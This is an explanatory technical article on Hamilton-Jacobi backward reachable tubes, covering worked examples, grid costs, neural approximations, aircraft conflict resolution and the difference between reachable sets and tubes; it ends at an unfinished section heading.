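# Hamilton-Jacobi backward reachable tubes and their neural approximations

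## What a backward reachable tube is and what can support a claim about one

In control theory, the backward reachable tube of a system is the set of states from which disturbances can force the system into failure within a given time, whatever its controller does. From any state outside the tube, some choice of control avoids failure for that long. Engineers compute these tubes for aircraft, cars, drones and other robots, mainly to find out how close to danger a machine can get before avoiding an accident must take priority over its task. The most general method computes the tube by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the field its name, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

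A dynamical system is one whose condition changes over time by a fixed rule. The state x is the list of numbers that describes that condition at one moment. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives position, heading and velocity as typical entries for a robot. The control u is whatever the controller chooses at each moment, such as braking or steering, within the limits of the machinery. The disturbance d is an input the controller does not choose, such as a gust, a slippery road or another driver, and it is also assumed to have limits. The rule ẋ = f(x, u, d) gives the rate at which the state changes for each combination of state, control and disturbance. The problem also needs a failure set, which contains the states that count as failure, and a horizon, which is the length of time that matters.

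*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates these terms with two aircraft in cruise. Failure means coming closer than the five miles of horizontal separation that the US aviation authority requires. The controller flies one aircraft, and the other aircraft is the disturbance. The analysis treats the other pilot as an opponent who sees each control as it happens and responds at once, but doesn't know later ones in advance. Few pilots behave like that, and wind doesn't respond to the controller at all, but this pessimistic assumption makes a guarantee possible because whatever holds against the worst permitted disturbance also holds against every milder one.

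### A car braking before a wall

A car is heading straight for a wall. Its state consists of its distance s to the wall and its speed v toward it. The control is the brake, which can slow the car at a rate of at most a. Failure is s ≤ 0, so touching the wall counts. There is no disturbance yet.

Full braking stops the car after v/a seconds, over a distance of v²/(2a). No permitted control stops it sooner, so a car in any state with s ≤ v²/(2a) will reach the wall whatever the control. At 10 m/s with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the braking distance is 100/10 = 10 metres. A car 8 metres from the wall at that speed has not hit it yet but cannot avoid it. Whether a given distance is enough depends on the speed. A car 12 metres away can stop in time from 10 m/s but not from 12 m/s, which requires 14.4 metres. Derajić uses the same example with a robot to distinguish being clear of the wall now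 from being able to stay clear of it.

The tube also depends on the horizon. Under full braking, the car takes two seconds to stop and covers 7.5 metres in the first second, so for a one-second horizon the tube at this speed reaches only 7.5 metres from the wall. For a two-second horizon it reaches 10 metres, and longer horizons don't extend it. In many systems, the tube similarly stops growing after some horizon. For a model car on a race track, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, found that the calculation settled at a horizon of five seconds.

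Now suppose the road is wet and full braking can produce any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s². In the worst case the braking distance is 100/8 = 12.5 metres, so the car at 12 metres, which was previously safe, is now inside the tube. Only the assumption about braking on this road has changed, and a tube means little unless that assumption is stated.

### One function for all states

Hamilton-Jacobi theory assigns each state a number that determines whether it is in the tube. The definition starts from a failure function g, which is zero or negative exactly on the failure set. A common choice is the signed distance, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car, g is s. The value function V(τ, x) is the smallest value g takes within the remaining time τ, starting from x, when the control maximizes that smallest value and the disturbance minimizes it. The tube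 is the set of states where V is zero or negative.

For the car on a dry road, with enough time to stop, V = s − v²/(2a). At 14 metres and 10 m/s, V is 4, so the car can keep at least 4 metres from the wall. At 8 metres and the same speed, V is −2, because the car in the model passes through the wall and stops 2 metres behind it. The sign of V therefore shows whether the car can stop before the wall, and its size gives the margin in metres. V never exceeds g, because the minimum over time includes the present moment. In this example, the difference between g and V is exactly the braking distance.

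A rollout, meaning one simulated trajectory, starts from a single state and follows a single choice of control and disturbance. Each starting state needs its own rollout, and no finite number of rollouts can cover every disturbance that might occur, which is why Bansal and colleagues consider most simulation-based checks insufficient. The value function V can cover all states at once because its values at neighbouring states depend on one another. If the system runs for a hundredth of a second, the value at the starting state is the smaller of g at that state and the value at the state where the system arrives, with control and disturbance both chosen as well as possible. With no time remaining, V equals g everywhere, so a calculation can start there and work backward in short steps, filling in all states together. As the steps shrink, this relation between neighbouring values becomes the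 Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

V also provides a controller, because its slope at a state shows which control raises the margin fastest, or lowers it least. Engineers use this controller in a safety filter, which lets any other controller act until the state nears the tube and then applies the safest control.

### What a grid costs

Few realistic systems have a formula as short as the car's. The standard method therefore stores V at the points of a grid laid over the state space and interpolates between them. The trouble is that each new state variable multiplies the number of points. This is the curse of dimensionality, and arithmetic is enough to show it. With 101 points per axis and 8 bytes per stored value, one copy of V needs the following:

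| State variables | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 82 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8.2 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.83 gigabytes |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 × 10¹² | 8.5 terabytes |
| 9 | 1.09 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 million terabytes |

Nine variables is not an exotic number. Three vehicles that each have two coordinates and a heading already make nine.

Faster hardware has greatly reduced the time needed to solve low-dimensional problems. In 2008, a three-dimensional collision problem took 20 minutes, according to Mitchell (2008) in *Eulerian Approaches to Backward Reachability*. The field's standard test problem is Air3D, a game between two vehicles in relative coordinates. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve it on 101 points per axis in 102 milliseconds on one graphics processor.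 In four dimensions, though, even 51 points per axis takes them 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a control loop that runs thirty times a second. They write that "we only move the constants", meaning that the exponential growth remains.

Without the demand for real-time speed, Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions on standard hardware, and Derajić at five or six. Reaching that many dimensions means compromising on resolution. The five-dimensional race-track grid of Wang and colleagues has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million, with only 13 values for the speed. The computation can also need far more memory than a single copy of V. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) reports 12.7 hours and 97 gigabytes for a four-dimensional problem with 100 points per axis, where one copy would fill less than one gigabyte. A finer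 grid also needs shorter time steps to stay numerically stable, so halving the spacing in six dimensions means 64 times as many points and twice as many steps.

A grid calculation can take days and still be too coarse for reliable control. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes one for a six-dimensional model of a small racing car that ran for over 115 hours and produced a 2.4-gigabyte file. If each value takes 8 bytes and every axis has the same number of points, that is only about 26 points per axis. The controller that used the file crashed before completing three laps, which the paper attributes to interpolation between the coarse values.

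### The best controller and a given controller

The tube described so far contains the states from which even the best possible control cannot prevent failure. The set of states from which the installed controller would allow failure can be very different, though people describe both sets in much the same words.

Suppose the car's software never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², for passenger comfort. At 10 m/s, the car then needs 20 metres to stop, although its brakes could stop it in 10. If it is 15 metres from the wall, it is outside the tube under best control but will crash under this software. The tube under a given controller always contains the tube under best control and is often much larger.

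*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses an emergency-braking task to show that the states from which a car avoids a collision depend on its controller, even when the brakes stay the same. The controller is a policy, a fixed rule from states to controls, which is improved by trial and error. After 50 training steps, it drives into states from which a collision is inevitable. After 10,000 steps, the region it can keep safe has grown toward the largest region any policy could keep safe. When the controller relies on a camera, safety also depends on how the software interprets the image. In one case in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), a controller infers its braking command from an image of the road, so a misread image can lead to a collision that the brakes could have prevented.

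Checking a given controller and finding the largest safe set call for different methods. To check a controller, one can start from a set of initial states and propagate the whole set forward in time. Wang and colleagues note that this verifies one particular combination of system and controller and does not yield the largest safe set. A crash in a rollout shows that the controller fails from that state, but another controller might have avoided the crash. If there is no disturbance, a rollout without a crash shows that some control keeps the system safe from that state over that horizon. With a disturbance, it shows only that the control worked against the disturbance that occurred.

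A safety filter uses V to decide when to override a controller. If V is exact and the filter acts in time, the system can fail only from states already in the true tube, whatever controller it uses. If V is wrong, the filter may not intervene in a false-safe state, which is an unsafe state that the approximate tube leaves out. These errors matter most, because the opposite error, wrongly including a safe state in the tube, restricts the machine's movement somewhat.

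### What a claim can rest on

A claim about a backward reachable tube can rest on a proof, a closed formula, a grid calculation, a trained network, a statistical test, a bound that holds at every state, or a trial. This list needs to be somewhat finer than the one at the start of Mitchell's lecture slides, which ranks construction first among ways to validate a design, followed by verification, simulation and intuition, with assertion and intimidation at the bottom. Mitchell borrowed that ranking from the engineer Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli.

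A proof shows what follows from the model, but not whether the real brakes deliver 5 m/s². A closed formula gives the same certainty for particular numbers, but only for systems simple enough to have one. The braking car has such a formula, and for linear systems Bansal and colleagues describe one that gives the value at any single state by solving an optimization problem, without a grid. A closed formula can miss anything the simplified model leaves out, such as a skid or a bend in the road.

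A grid calculation approaches the true value function as the spacing shrinks, but any actual calculation uses a finite spacing and so has some error. The error matters most at the tube's edge, where V is near zero and even rounding can change whether a state is classified as inside the tube. When Weekly and Bayen switched from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, up to 0.1 percent of the grid cells in their four-dimensional cases changed classification. They advise treating a thin band along the edge as uncertain.

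When the grid becomes too large, a neural network can replace it. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) trained a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly drawn states, so the memory it needs depends on how complicated V is rather than on the number of grid points. A network can satisfy the equation well on average while its learned value still has the wrong sign at a particular state. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) explain in *ConDR* that the residual, the amount by which the network fails the equation at a point, can push the learned value above or below the true one. Ordinary training penalizes both directions equally, so false-safe states can be as common as false alarms. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) goes further and argues that ordinary training is biased toward the unsafe side.

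A statistical test checks randomly drawn states and gives an upper bound, at a stated confidence level, on the share of states wrongly labeled safe. Even if that share is small, those states may be concentrated in a region where the system spends much of its time.

Bounding the residual at every state removes that gap. For a network whose value starts from g and never exceeds it, Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual is at most δ everywhere, the states with a learned value of at most δT contain the whole true tube for horizon T. With distances in metres, a δ of 0.1 metres per second and a horizon of two seconds, every state with a learned margin of 0.2 metres or less would count as unsafe. Establishing such a δ is hard because, as they acknowledge, a finite sample of states supports only a probabilistic estimate of it. A valid bound can also be useless, since a tube that contains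 every state satisfies it without identifying any state as safe. Even a useful bound applies only to the modelled system.

Only a trial on the real machine includes the actual tyres, sensors and delays. It covers only the runs that took place, with their starting states and the disturbances that occurred that day. A failure can still refute a claim, and a simulated failure may be enough, as it was when the controller with the coarse six-dimensional grid failed the three-lap test.

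## Aircraft conflict resolution, the first application, and its test on recorded traffic

Treating another aircraft as an opponent is an idea from military research. In the early 1950s Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied how a torpedo should chase a ship or a rocket should chase a bomber, and how the target should evade. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) defines a differential game, in which two players with opposite aims steer one continuously moving system. In the preface to his 1965 book on the subject, Isaacs pointed out that the same techniques could be used for collision avoidance.

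Isaacs studied a game in which one car chases another on an open plane, but treated only the case of a faster pursuer. In 1972 Merz, in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, solved the case in which both cars have the same speed and the same tightest turn. The pursuer wins by coming within a fixed distance, the capture radius, so only the ratio of that radius to the turning radius matters. Merz looked for the surface that encloses all the positions from which the pursuer can force a capture. The region inside it is a backward reachable tube with no time limit, if capture counts as failure, the evader as the control and the pursuer as the disturbance. To find the surface, Merz started from the moments at which the pursuer just grazes the capture radius and followed both players' best paths backward in time. The region is finite because, once both cars point the same way, the evader can keep the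 distance between them constant by copying every turn the pursuer makes.

A plan to loosen air traffic control gave this mathematics a practical use in the 1990s. Airliners followed fixed airways, and controllers on the ground kept them apart by voice radio. US traffic was forecast to grow by 3 to 5 percent a year, and most control centres ran computers that were nearly 30 years old. Under the plan, called free flight, pilots would choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds, using satellite positioning and data links. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 1998 that controllers would still have the final say. But without fixed airways, two aircraft could come into conflict anywhere, and an avoiding manoeuvre would have to work whatever the other aircraft did. In the same year, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry presented a method for proving that a manoeuvre meets this requirement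 in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*. They remarked that the collision warnings already in cockpits had not been formally verified.

### Two aircraft in relative coordinates

Two aircraft at the same altitude need six numbers: two coordinates and a heading for each. Whether they are in conflict depends only on where the second aircraft is as seen from the first, so three numbers are enough. Put the origin at aircraft 1, with the xᵣ axis pointing along its nose and the yᵣ axis to its left. If the aircraft have positions (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and headings φ₁ and φ₂, the relative state is

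xᵣ = (x₂ − x₁) cos φ₁ + (y₂ − y₁) sin φ₁

yᵣ = −(x₂ − x₁) sin φ₁ + (y₂ − y₁) cos φ₁

φᵣ = φ₂ − φ₁

Each aircraft flies at a fixed speed, v₁ or v₂, in the direction of its heading. The control u is the turn rate of aircraft 1 and the disturbance d is the turn rate of aircraft 2, both within known limits and both positive to the left. Differentiating the three lines above gives the equations of motion that Tomlin and colleagues used:

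ẋᵣ = −v₁ + v₂ cos φᵣ + u yᵣ

ẏᵣ = v₂ sin φᵣ − u xᵣ

φ̇ᵣ = d − u

The term −v₁ appears because aircraft 1 flies toward whatever is ahead of it. The two terms with v₂ are the forward and sideways parts of the other aircraft's motion. The terms u yᵣ and −u xᵣ appear because the coordinates rotate with aircraft 1, so when it turns left, everything around it swings to the right.

US rules at the time gave each aircraft in cruise a protected zone with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles. Two zones overlap when the aircraft are less than five nautical miles apart, so a suitable failure function is g = √(xᵣ² + yᵣ²) − 5. Because g doesn't depend on the relative heading φᵣ, the failure set is the same disc at every value of φᵣ and forms a cylinder along the φᵣ axis.

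These equations and this cylinder define the game now called Air3D. With equal speeds and equal turn limits, it is Merz's game with the evader at the origin instead of the pursuer. The two versions are not mirror images, so Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, reworked Merz's solution for the evader-centered version. This gave researchers exact points on the tube's surface to compare with computed ones.

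Since u and d appear in the equations only as multipliers, the best choice for either aircraft is nearly always to turn at the full rate. The slope of the value function determines whether to turn left or right. Merz also found stretches where the pursuer does best to fly straight.

### Why the tube lies ahead

In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) describe the tube for this problem as extending many miles in front of the aircraft but not significantly behind it. The first equation of motion shows why. Suppose neither aircraft turns. If they fly straight towards each other, cos φᵣ is −1 and the gap shrinks at v₁ + v₂, so two airliners at 480 knots approach each other at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they fly in the same direction, cos φᵣ is 1 and the gap changes at v₂ − v₁. This is zero at equal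 speeds, so the aircraft behind can't catch the one ahead.

Turning complicates this, but Merz's solution still allows an exact calculation. If both airliners fly at 480 knots and can turn at up to one degree per second, their tightest turn has a radius of about 7.6 nautical miles. For an intruder coming head-on, the tube reaches about 24 nautical miles ahead of aircraft 1. From that distance, the two aircraft would come within five miles of each other in about 70 seconds if they flew straight. Aircraft 1 can turn away at once, but the intruder can turn to pursue it, and in the worst case they reach the five-mile limit after about 140 seconds. Behind aircraft 1, the tube stops at the five-mile circle.

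When the aircraft have opposite headings, the tube is also narrow. It is never wider than the five-mile circle, because aircraft 1 has enough room to turn away from an intruder more than five miles to one side. These figures are for identical aircraft. A faster intruder would also extend the tube farther behind aircraft 1.

### A manoeuvre with several modes

Controllers usually ask pilots for a sequence of simple steps, which pilots understand and autopilots can fly, rather than continuous turns at the limit. To check a whole sequence, Tomlin and colleagues modelled it as a hybrid system, whose state consists of a discrete mode and the continuous quantities that change while the mode lasts. The system can jump from one mode to another when some condition holds, and the continuous quantities may change abruptly at the jump.

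The main example is a detour. Two aircraft cruise until they are a certain distance apart, then both turn by 45 degrees. They fly on until each has moved sideways by a set amount, return to the original heading, and later make the opposite turn to get back on course. This gives four modes: cruise, left, straight and right. The model treats turns as instantaneous, so each turn rotates the relative coordinates by 45 degrees. Between turns the aircraft fly straight, and the speed of the other aircraft is uncertain, lying anywhere from 1 to 5 in the paper's scaled units.

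For each mode, they computed the states from which the other aircraft could cause a loss of separation if the mode never changed. A state is unavoidably unsafe only if it is unsafe in every mode, because otherwise a timely switch leads to safety. Since a switch helps only if it leads to a safe state, they had to repeat the calculation to account for switching. After three rounds the unsafe set stopped changing. The resulting map of the 25-mile zone around the aircraft shows where cruising on is safe, where a turn to one particular side is needed, where a turn to either side will do, and where neither cruising nor turning is safe. The states outside this last region form the largest set of starting states from which this manoeuvre is safe. If the map is used as a safety filter, the pilot can pursue other aims, such as saving fuel, everywhere except at the edge of the unsafe set.

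The proof depends on both aircraft turning at the same moment and by the same angle. It covers a pilot whose speed is uncertain but not one who ignores the manoeuvre. In the game without modes, the other aircraft can turn freely. For that game, Tomlin and colleagues in 1998 traced the edge of the tube back only to the first moment at which one of the aircraft should reverse its turn. Beyond such moments the value function can have kinks, which their derivation excluded, and they left the numerical solution for later.

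### Sixteen hundred cases from Oakland

By 2005 Mitchell and colleagues had a numerical method that could handle the kinks, and they tested the resulting tubes on recorded traffic. They took each aircraft's speed and range of turn rates from the Enhanced Traffic Management System, which stores flight plans and successive radar positions for aircraft across the United States. They had already computed tubes for many realistic combinations of these values, so to check a pair of aircraft they looked up the right tube and checked whether the other aircraft was inside it.

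Each pair required two checks, because each aircraft is a threat to the other. In one recorded case, a flight from Philadelphia was approaching San Francisco while another was flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles. Mitchell and colleagues first treated the Anchorage flight as the pursuer and the Philadelphia flight as the evader, and then swapped the roles. One of the aircraft was inside the other's tube. Later radar data show that the controller dealt with the conflict by ordering the Philadelphia flight down to 24,000 feet.

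The test on recorded traffic covered about 1,600 cases from the Oakland centre, which handles northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

The false alarm rate, three in 1,600 cases or about 0.2 percent, is the more informative half of the result, because a method that assumes the worst of every other pilot could easily have raised many more. The low rate suggests that a model with fixed speeds, limited turn rates and a flat plane describes cruising airliners well enough to be useful. The narrow shape of the tube for opposing traffic may also help explain it. The model leaves out climbing and descending, which is how the controller resolved the San Francisco case, so some pairs inside the tube could still escape vertically.

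The absence of missed conflicts is weaker evidence. Even if all 1,600 cases had been independent, genuine conflicts, finding no misses would only rule out a miss rate above about 0.19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A sample of ordinary traffic that size contains far fewer genuine conflicts, and controllers usually step in before anyone can see whether separation would have been lost. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, note that near collisions are too rare to estimate their frequency well from radar recordings, so engineers generate artificial encounters from statistical models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* (1999) used about two million of them.

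The recorded traffic over California can't show whether the tube's edge is in the right place. The edge marks where an opponent who plays perfectly could only just cause a collision, and no pilot in the recordings was trying to cause one. Only the proof and the comparison with Merz's solution provide evidence that the edge is correct.

Recordings of cases in which something went wrong provide a more demanding test. Paielli, an engineer at NASA, describes a test of another alerting tool, TSAFE, on archived operational errors. TSAFE gave timely warnings more consistently than Conflict Alert, the older system that warned US controllers of imminent conflicts, and gave substantially fewer false alerts.

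### What aircraft carry instead

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the reachability method for identifying conflicts between aircraft in cruise. There is no sign that it entered service, and the official and laboratory accounts of onboard systems describe other designs.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last resort for when air traffic control has failed. Congress required it in 1987 after a series of mid-air collisions, and Suchy (2024), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*, puts the number of equipped aircraft at about 30,000 worldwide. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain that it issues instructions to climb or descend only 15 to 35 seconds before a predicted collision. Tomlin and colleagues, by comparison, suggested computing the tube for a horizon of about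 20 minutes.

TCAS projects both aircraft's current motion forward in a straight line and estimates the time until they are closest. If that time and the predicted miss distance are both small, it compares a climb with a descent. In each case it assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g, while the other aircraft continues as before. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the slowest climb or descent that gives enough. It never advises a turn, because it measures the other aircraft's direction too inaccurately. Engineers wrote these rules by hand and adjusted them over decades by studying simulated encounters that went badly. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, report that nobody can now reconstruct the reasons for some of them.

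A game against an opponent allows for an intruder that changes its motion. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended, as an air traffic controller had instructed, and the two aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the accident, but the rules then did not allow it.

The designers of the successor, ACAS X, responded to this weakness by using probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. Their 2010 report for the US aviation authority has a chapter on alternative approaches, with sections on potential fields, random trees, geometric optimization and policy search but none on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Like a reachability calculation, their method divides the possible situations into a grid and works backward from the moment of a potential collision. At each step, though, it averages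 over what the pilots are likely to do, while a reachability calculation assumes they do the most harmful thing they could. The method assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert, then stores the action with the lowest expected total penalty for each situation. According to the 2012 article, the resulting table takes up about 300 megabytes and took ten minutes to compute.

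This way of choosing suits a device that interrupts pilots, who may stop trusting it if they hear too many unnecessary alerts. In some situations, more than 80 percent of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. In simulations, ACAS X cut the collision risk by 47 percent compared with TCAS and issued 40 percent fewer alerts. A backward reachable tube could not weigh collision risk against unnecessary alerts, because it includes every state from which some permitted behaviour leads to failure, however unlikely that behaviour is. ACAS X can withhold an alert in such a state if the danger is improbable enough, so it does not guarantee safety against every permitted behaviour. Its performance also depends on how well its model describes the traffic. The model did not include approaches to parallel runways, and ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS during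 them.

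## Backward reachable sets and backward reachable tubes

The backward reachable set for a time t contains the states from which the system can be in the failure set exactly t seconds later. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the system can be in the failure set at some moment within the next t seconds. An air traffic controller who needs to know whether two aircraft could come too close in the next twenty minutes needs the tube, because the set for exactly twenty minutes can leave out states from which the aircraft are certain to come too close earlier.

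The word "can" does not specify who chooses the inputs. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, worked out the consequences of each possibility. The analysis covers any system with one input u in which a starting state and an input signal determine a single path. Here ξ(s; x, u) is the state s seconds after starting at x under the input signal u, F is the failure set, ∃ means "there is", and ∀ means "for every".

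### When every input works toward failure

Suppose that nobody is trying to prevent failure, so a single harmful input signal is enough to make a start unsafe:

set at time t: { x : ∃u, ξ(t; x, u) ∈ F }

tube up to time t: { x : ∃u, ∃s ∈ [0, t], ξ(s; x, u) ∈ F }

Mitchell calls these maximal, because the input makes them as large as possible.

A car on a straight road must keep moving forward at between 1 and 2 metres per second. The failure set is the stretch from 0 to 1 metre, and the horizon is 5 seconds. If nobody controls the speed, a car that starts at x can be anywhere from x + t to x + 2t after t seconds. This range overlaps the failure set when x lies in [−2t, 1 − t], so that interval is the backward reachable set at time t. The union of these sets over all times from 0 to 5 seconds is [−10, 1]. The backward reachable tube is also [−10, 1], since a car at −10 can just reach 0 in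 5 seconds at full speed.

Mitchell proves that in the maximal case the tube always equals the union of the sets. The definitions require only that some time and some input exist, so the order in which we choose them doesn't matter.

One can also work forward from a set I of initial states. The forward reachable set contains the states the system can occupy at time t after starting in I, and the forward tube contains those it can occupy at any time up to t. In the maximal case, the system is safe for every input exactly when the forward sets and tube do not intersect F, or equivalently, when the backward sets and tube do not intersect I. For example, cars that start between −12 and −11 get no farther than −1 in 5 seconds, so they do not reach F, and their starting interval does not intersect the backward tube [−10, 1].

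The direction can then be chosen for convenience. When Mitchell wrote, forward algorithms had handled systems with hundreds of dimensions, while backward algorithms had not handled systems with many more than four. A system with a fixed controller belongs to the maximal case, because only the disturbance can still vary.

### When the control tries to escape

Now let a driver choose the speed in order to stay out of the failure set. A start is unsafe only if every input fails:

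set at time t: { x : ∀u, ξ(t; x, u) ∈ F }

tube up to time t: { x : ∀u, ∃s ∈ [0, t], ξ(s; x, u) ∈ F }

These are the minimal set and tube, because the input keeps them as small as possible.

For the car, the minimal tube is [−5, 1]. From −5, even the slowest car reaches 0 by the end of the horizon, and from anywhere nearer it arrives sooner. The sets are much smaller. A car starting at x is certain to be between 0 and 1 at time t only if x + t ≥ 0 and x + 2t ≤ 1, so the set is [−t, 1 − 2t]. This is [0, 1] at time 0, [−0.5, 0] after half a second, and the single point −1 after one second. For later times it is empty. The union of all the sets is therefore [−1, 1].

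The starting position −4 is in the tube but in none of the sets. A car that starts there is in the failure stretch from 4 to 5 seconds after the start if it drives at 1 metre per second, and from 2 to 2.5 seconds if it drives at 2 metres per second. These periods don't overlap, so for any given moment the driver can choose a speed that keeps the car out of the stretch at that moment. But the car passes through the stretch at some point whatever speed the driver chooses. An engineer who computed the tube as the union of all the sets would therefore label −4 safe, although a car starting there is certain to fail.

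The difference comes from the order in which the time and the input are chosen. For a set, the time is fixed first, so the driver only has to avoid failure at that moment. For a tube, the driver chooses the input first, and failure at any moment counts. If every input fails at one common moment, then every input fails at some moment, but the converse doesn't hold, because different inputs can fail at different moments. In the minimal case, the union of the sets therefore lies inside the tube and can be strictly smaller.

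Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, looked for conditions under which the union of the sets is still exact. Their method builds high-dimensional sets from low-dimensional ones, but it often can't build tubes this way because tubes don't record when a path enters the failure set. They state that the union equals the minimal tube if none of the sets is empty.

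The car is a counterexample if its failure set also includes everything beyond 100 metres. No set is then empty, because a car that starts at 200 metres is in the failure set at every moment. But −4 is still in the tube and in none of the sets. The error in the proof is to generalize from one control to all of them. A path that enters the failure set at some moment under one control is taken to show that its start belongs to the set for that moment, but membership requires every control to lead to the failure set at that same moment.

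In a test on a three-dimensional car model, their union matched a tube they computed directly. But they also used the union as the tube for a six-dimensional quadrotor avoiding a box, and that result may leave out unsafe states.

### Why forward analysis fails in the minimal case

Mitchell proves that when the control tries to escape, only the minimal backward tube can determine whether the system is safe. Every initial state in I has a safe control if and only if this tube does not intersect I. The table lists all eight constructs, with s ranging over [0, t]. Backward constructs are compared with I and forward constructs with F. For sets, the comparison covers every time up to t.

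| Construct | States it contains | What it shows if there is no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Backward maximal set | x : ∃u, ξ(t; x, u) ∈ F | Every input is safe |
| Backward maximal tube | x : ∃u, ∃s, ξ(s; x, u) ∈ F | Every input is safe |
| Forward maximal set | y : ∃u, ∃x ∈ I, ξ(t; x, u) = y | Every input is safe |
| Forward maximal tube | y : ∃u, ∃x ∈ I, ∃s, ξ(s; x, u) = y | Every input is safe |
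| Backward minimal set | x : ∀u, ξ(t; x, u) ∈ F | A safe control may or may not exist |
| Backward minimal tube | x : ∀u, ∃s, ξ(s; x, u) ∈ F | A safe control exists from each start |
| Forward minimal set | y : ∀u, ∃x ∈ I, ξ(t; x, u) = y | Nothing |
| Forward minimal tube | y : ∀u, ∃x ∈ I, ∃s, ξ(s; x, u) = y | Nothing |

Mitchell shows how the forward tube fails, using a point that moves right at speed 1 while the control chooses a vertical speed between −1 and 1. The initial region ends 3 units to the left of the failure set, and the two are centred at the same height. If the failure set is 4 units high, the point can always get around it. If it is 8 units high, a point starting in the middle of the initial region's right edge would have to move 4 units up or down in 3 seconds, which it can't do.

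The minimal backward tube consists of the failure set and a triangle pointing left from it, 2 units long for the low failure set and 4 for the high one. Only the longer triangle crosses the 3-unit gap to the initial region, so the backward tube gives the correct verdict in both cases. The minimal forward tube has its triangle to the right of the initial region, and the triangle's length depends on the height of that region. A tall initial region therefore causes a false alarm with the low failure set. With a low initial region, the forward tube does not overlap the high failure set, even though some initial states cannot avoid failure.

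If a failure state y lies outside the minimal forward tube, at least one input prevents the system from reaching y from any initial state. That same input may still steer the system from every initial state into another part of the failure set.

### A control and a disturbance together

Most applications have both a control and a disturbance. Write γ for the rule by which the disturbance responds to the control. Bansal and colleagues define the tube for this game as

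{ x : ∃γ, ∀u, ∃s ∈ [0, t], ξ(s; x, u, γ[u]) ∈ F }

and the set in the same way, but with the final time in place of "∃s". Because "for every control" remains in the definition, the union of the sets can still be smaller than the tube.

The same gap can appear when the states are a goal. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) state the result for both failure sets and goals in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*. With a goal, the control has to succeed against every disturbance, so the disturbance can change the arrival time. If the goal were the stretch from 0 to 1 and traffic determined the car's speed, a car at −4 would be certain to pass through the goal, but there would be no single time at which it was certain to be there.

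### Reaching a goal safely

Many tasks combine a goal with something to avoid. The reach-avoid tube contains the states from which the control can bring the system into a target set G within the horizon T, without touching the failure set on the way, whatever the disturbance does:

{ x : ∀γ, ∃u, ∃s ∈ [0, T], ξ(s) ∈ G and ξ(r) ∉ F for all r ∈ [0, s] }

Here ξ(s) is short for the state at time s under u and γ[u].

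Suppose the driver of the car wants to reach the stretch from 3 to 4 within 5 seconds. If there is nothing to avoid, the driver can start anywhere in [−7, 4], because the car covers 10 metres in that time at full speed. If the stretch from 0 to 1 is again the failure set, the driver must start in (1, 4], because a car from farther back would have to drive through the failure set.

This definition places no condition on what happens after the system reaches the target. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) adopt it in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* and contrast it with a stricter version, in which the system must avoid failure for the whole horizon. If the car's road had a second failure stretch from 6 to 7, the reach-avoid tube would still be (1, 4], but the stricter version would be empty, because a car that starts beyond 1 and can't stop would pass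 6 within 5 seconds.

*Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) distinguishes three cases. For the backward reachable set, the control brings the system into the target *at* the final time. For the backward reachable tube, it does so *by* the final time. For what the paper calls the stay tube, the control keeps the system in the target *until* the final time.

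### How to tell which one a paper means

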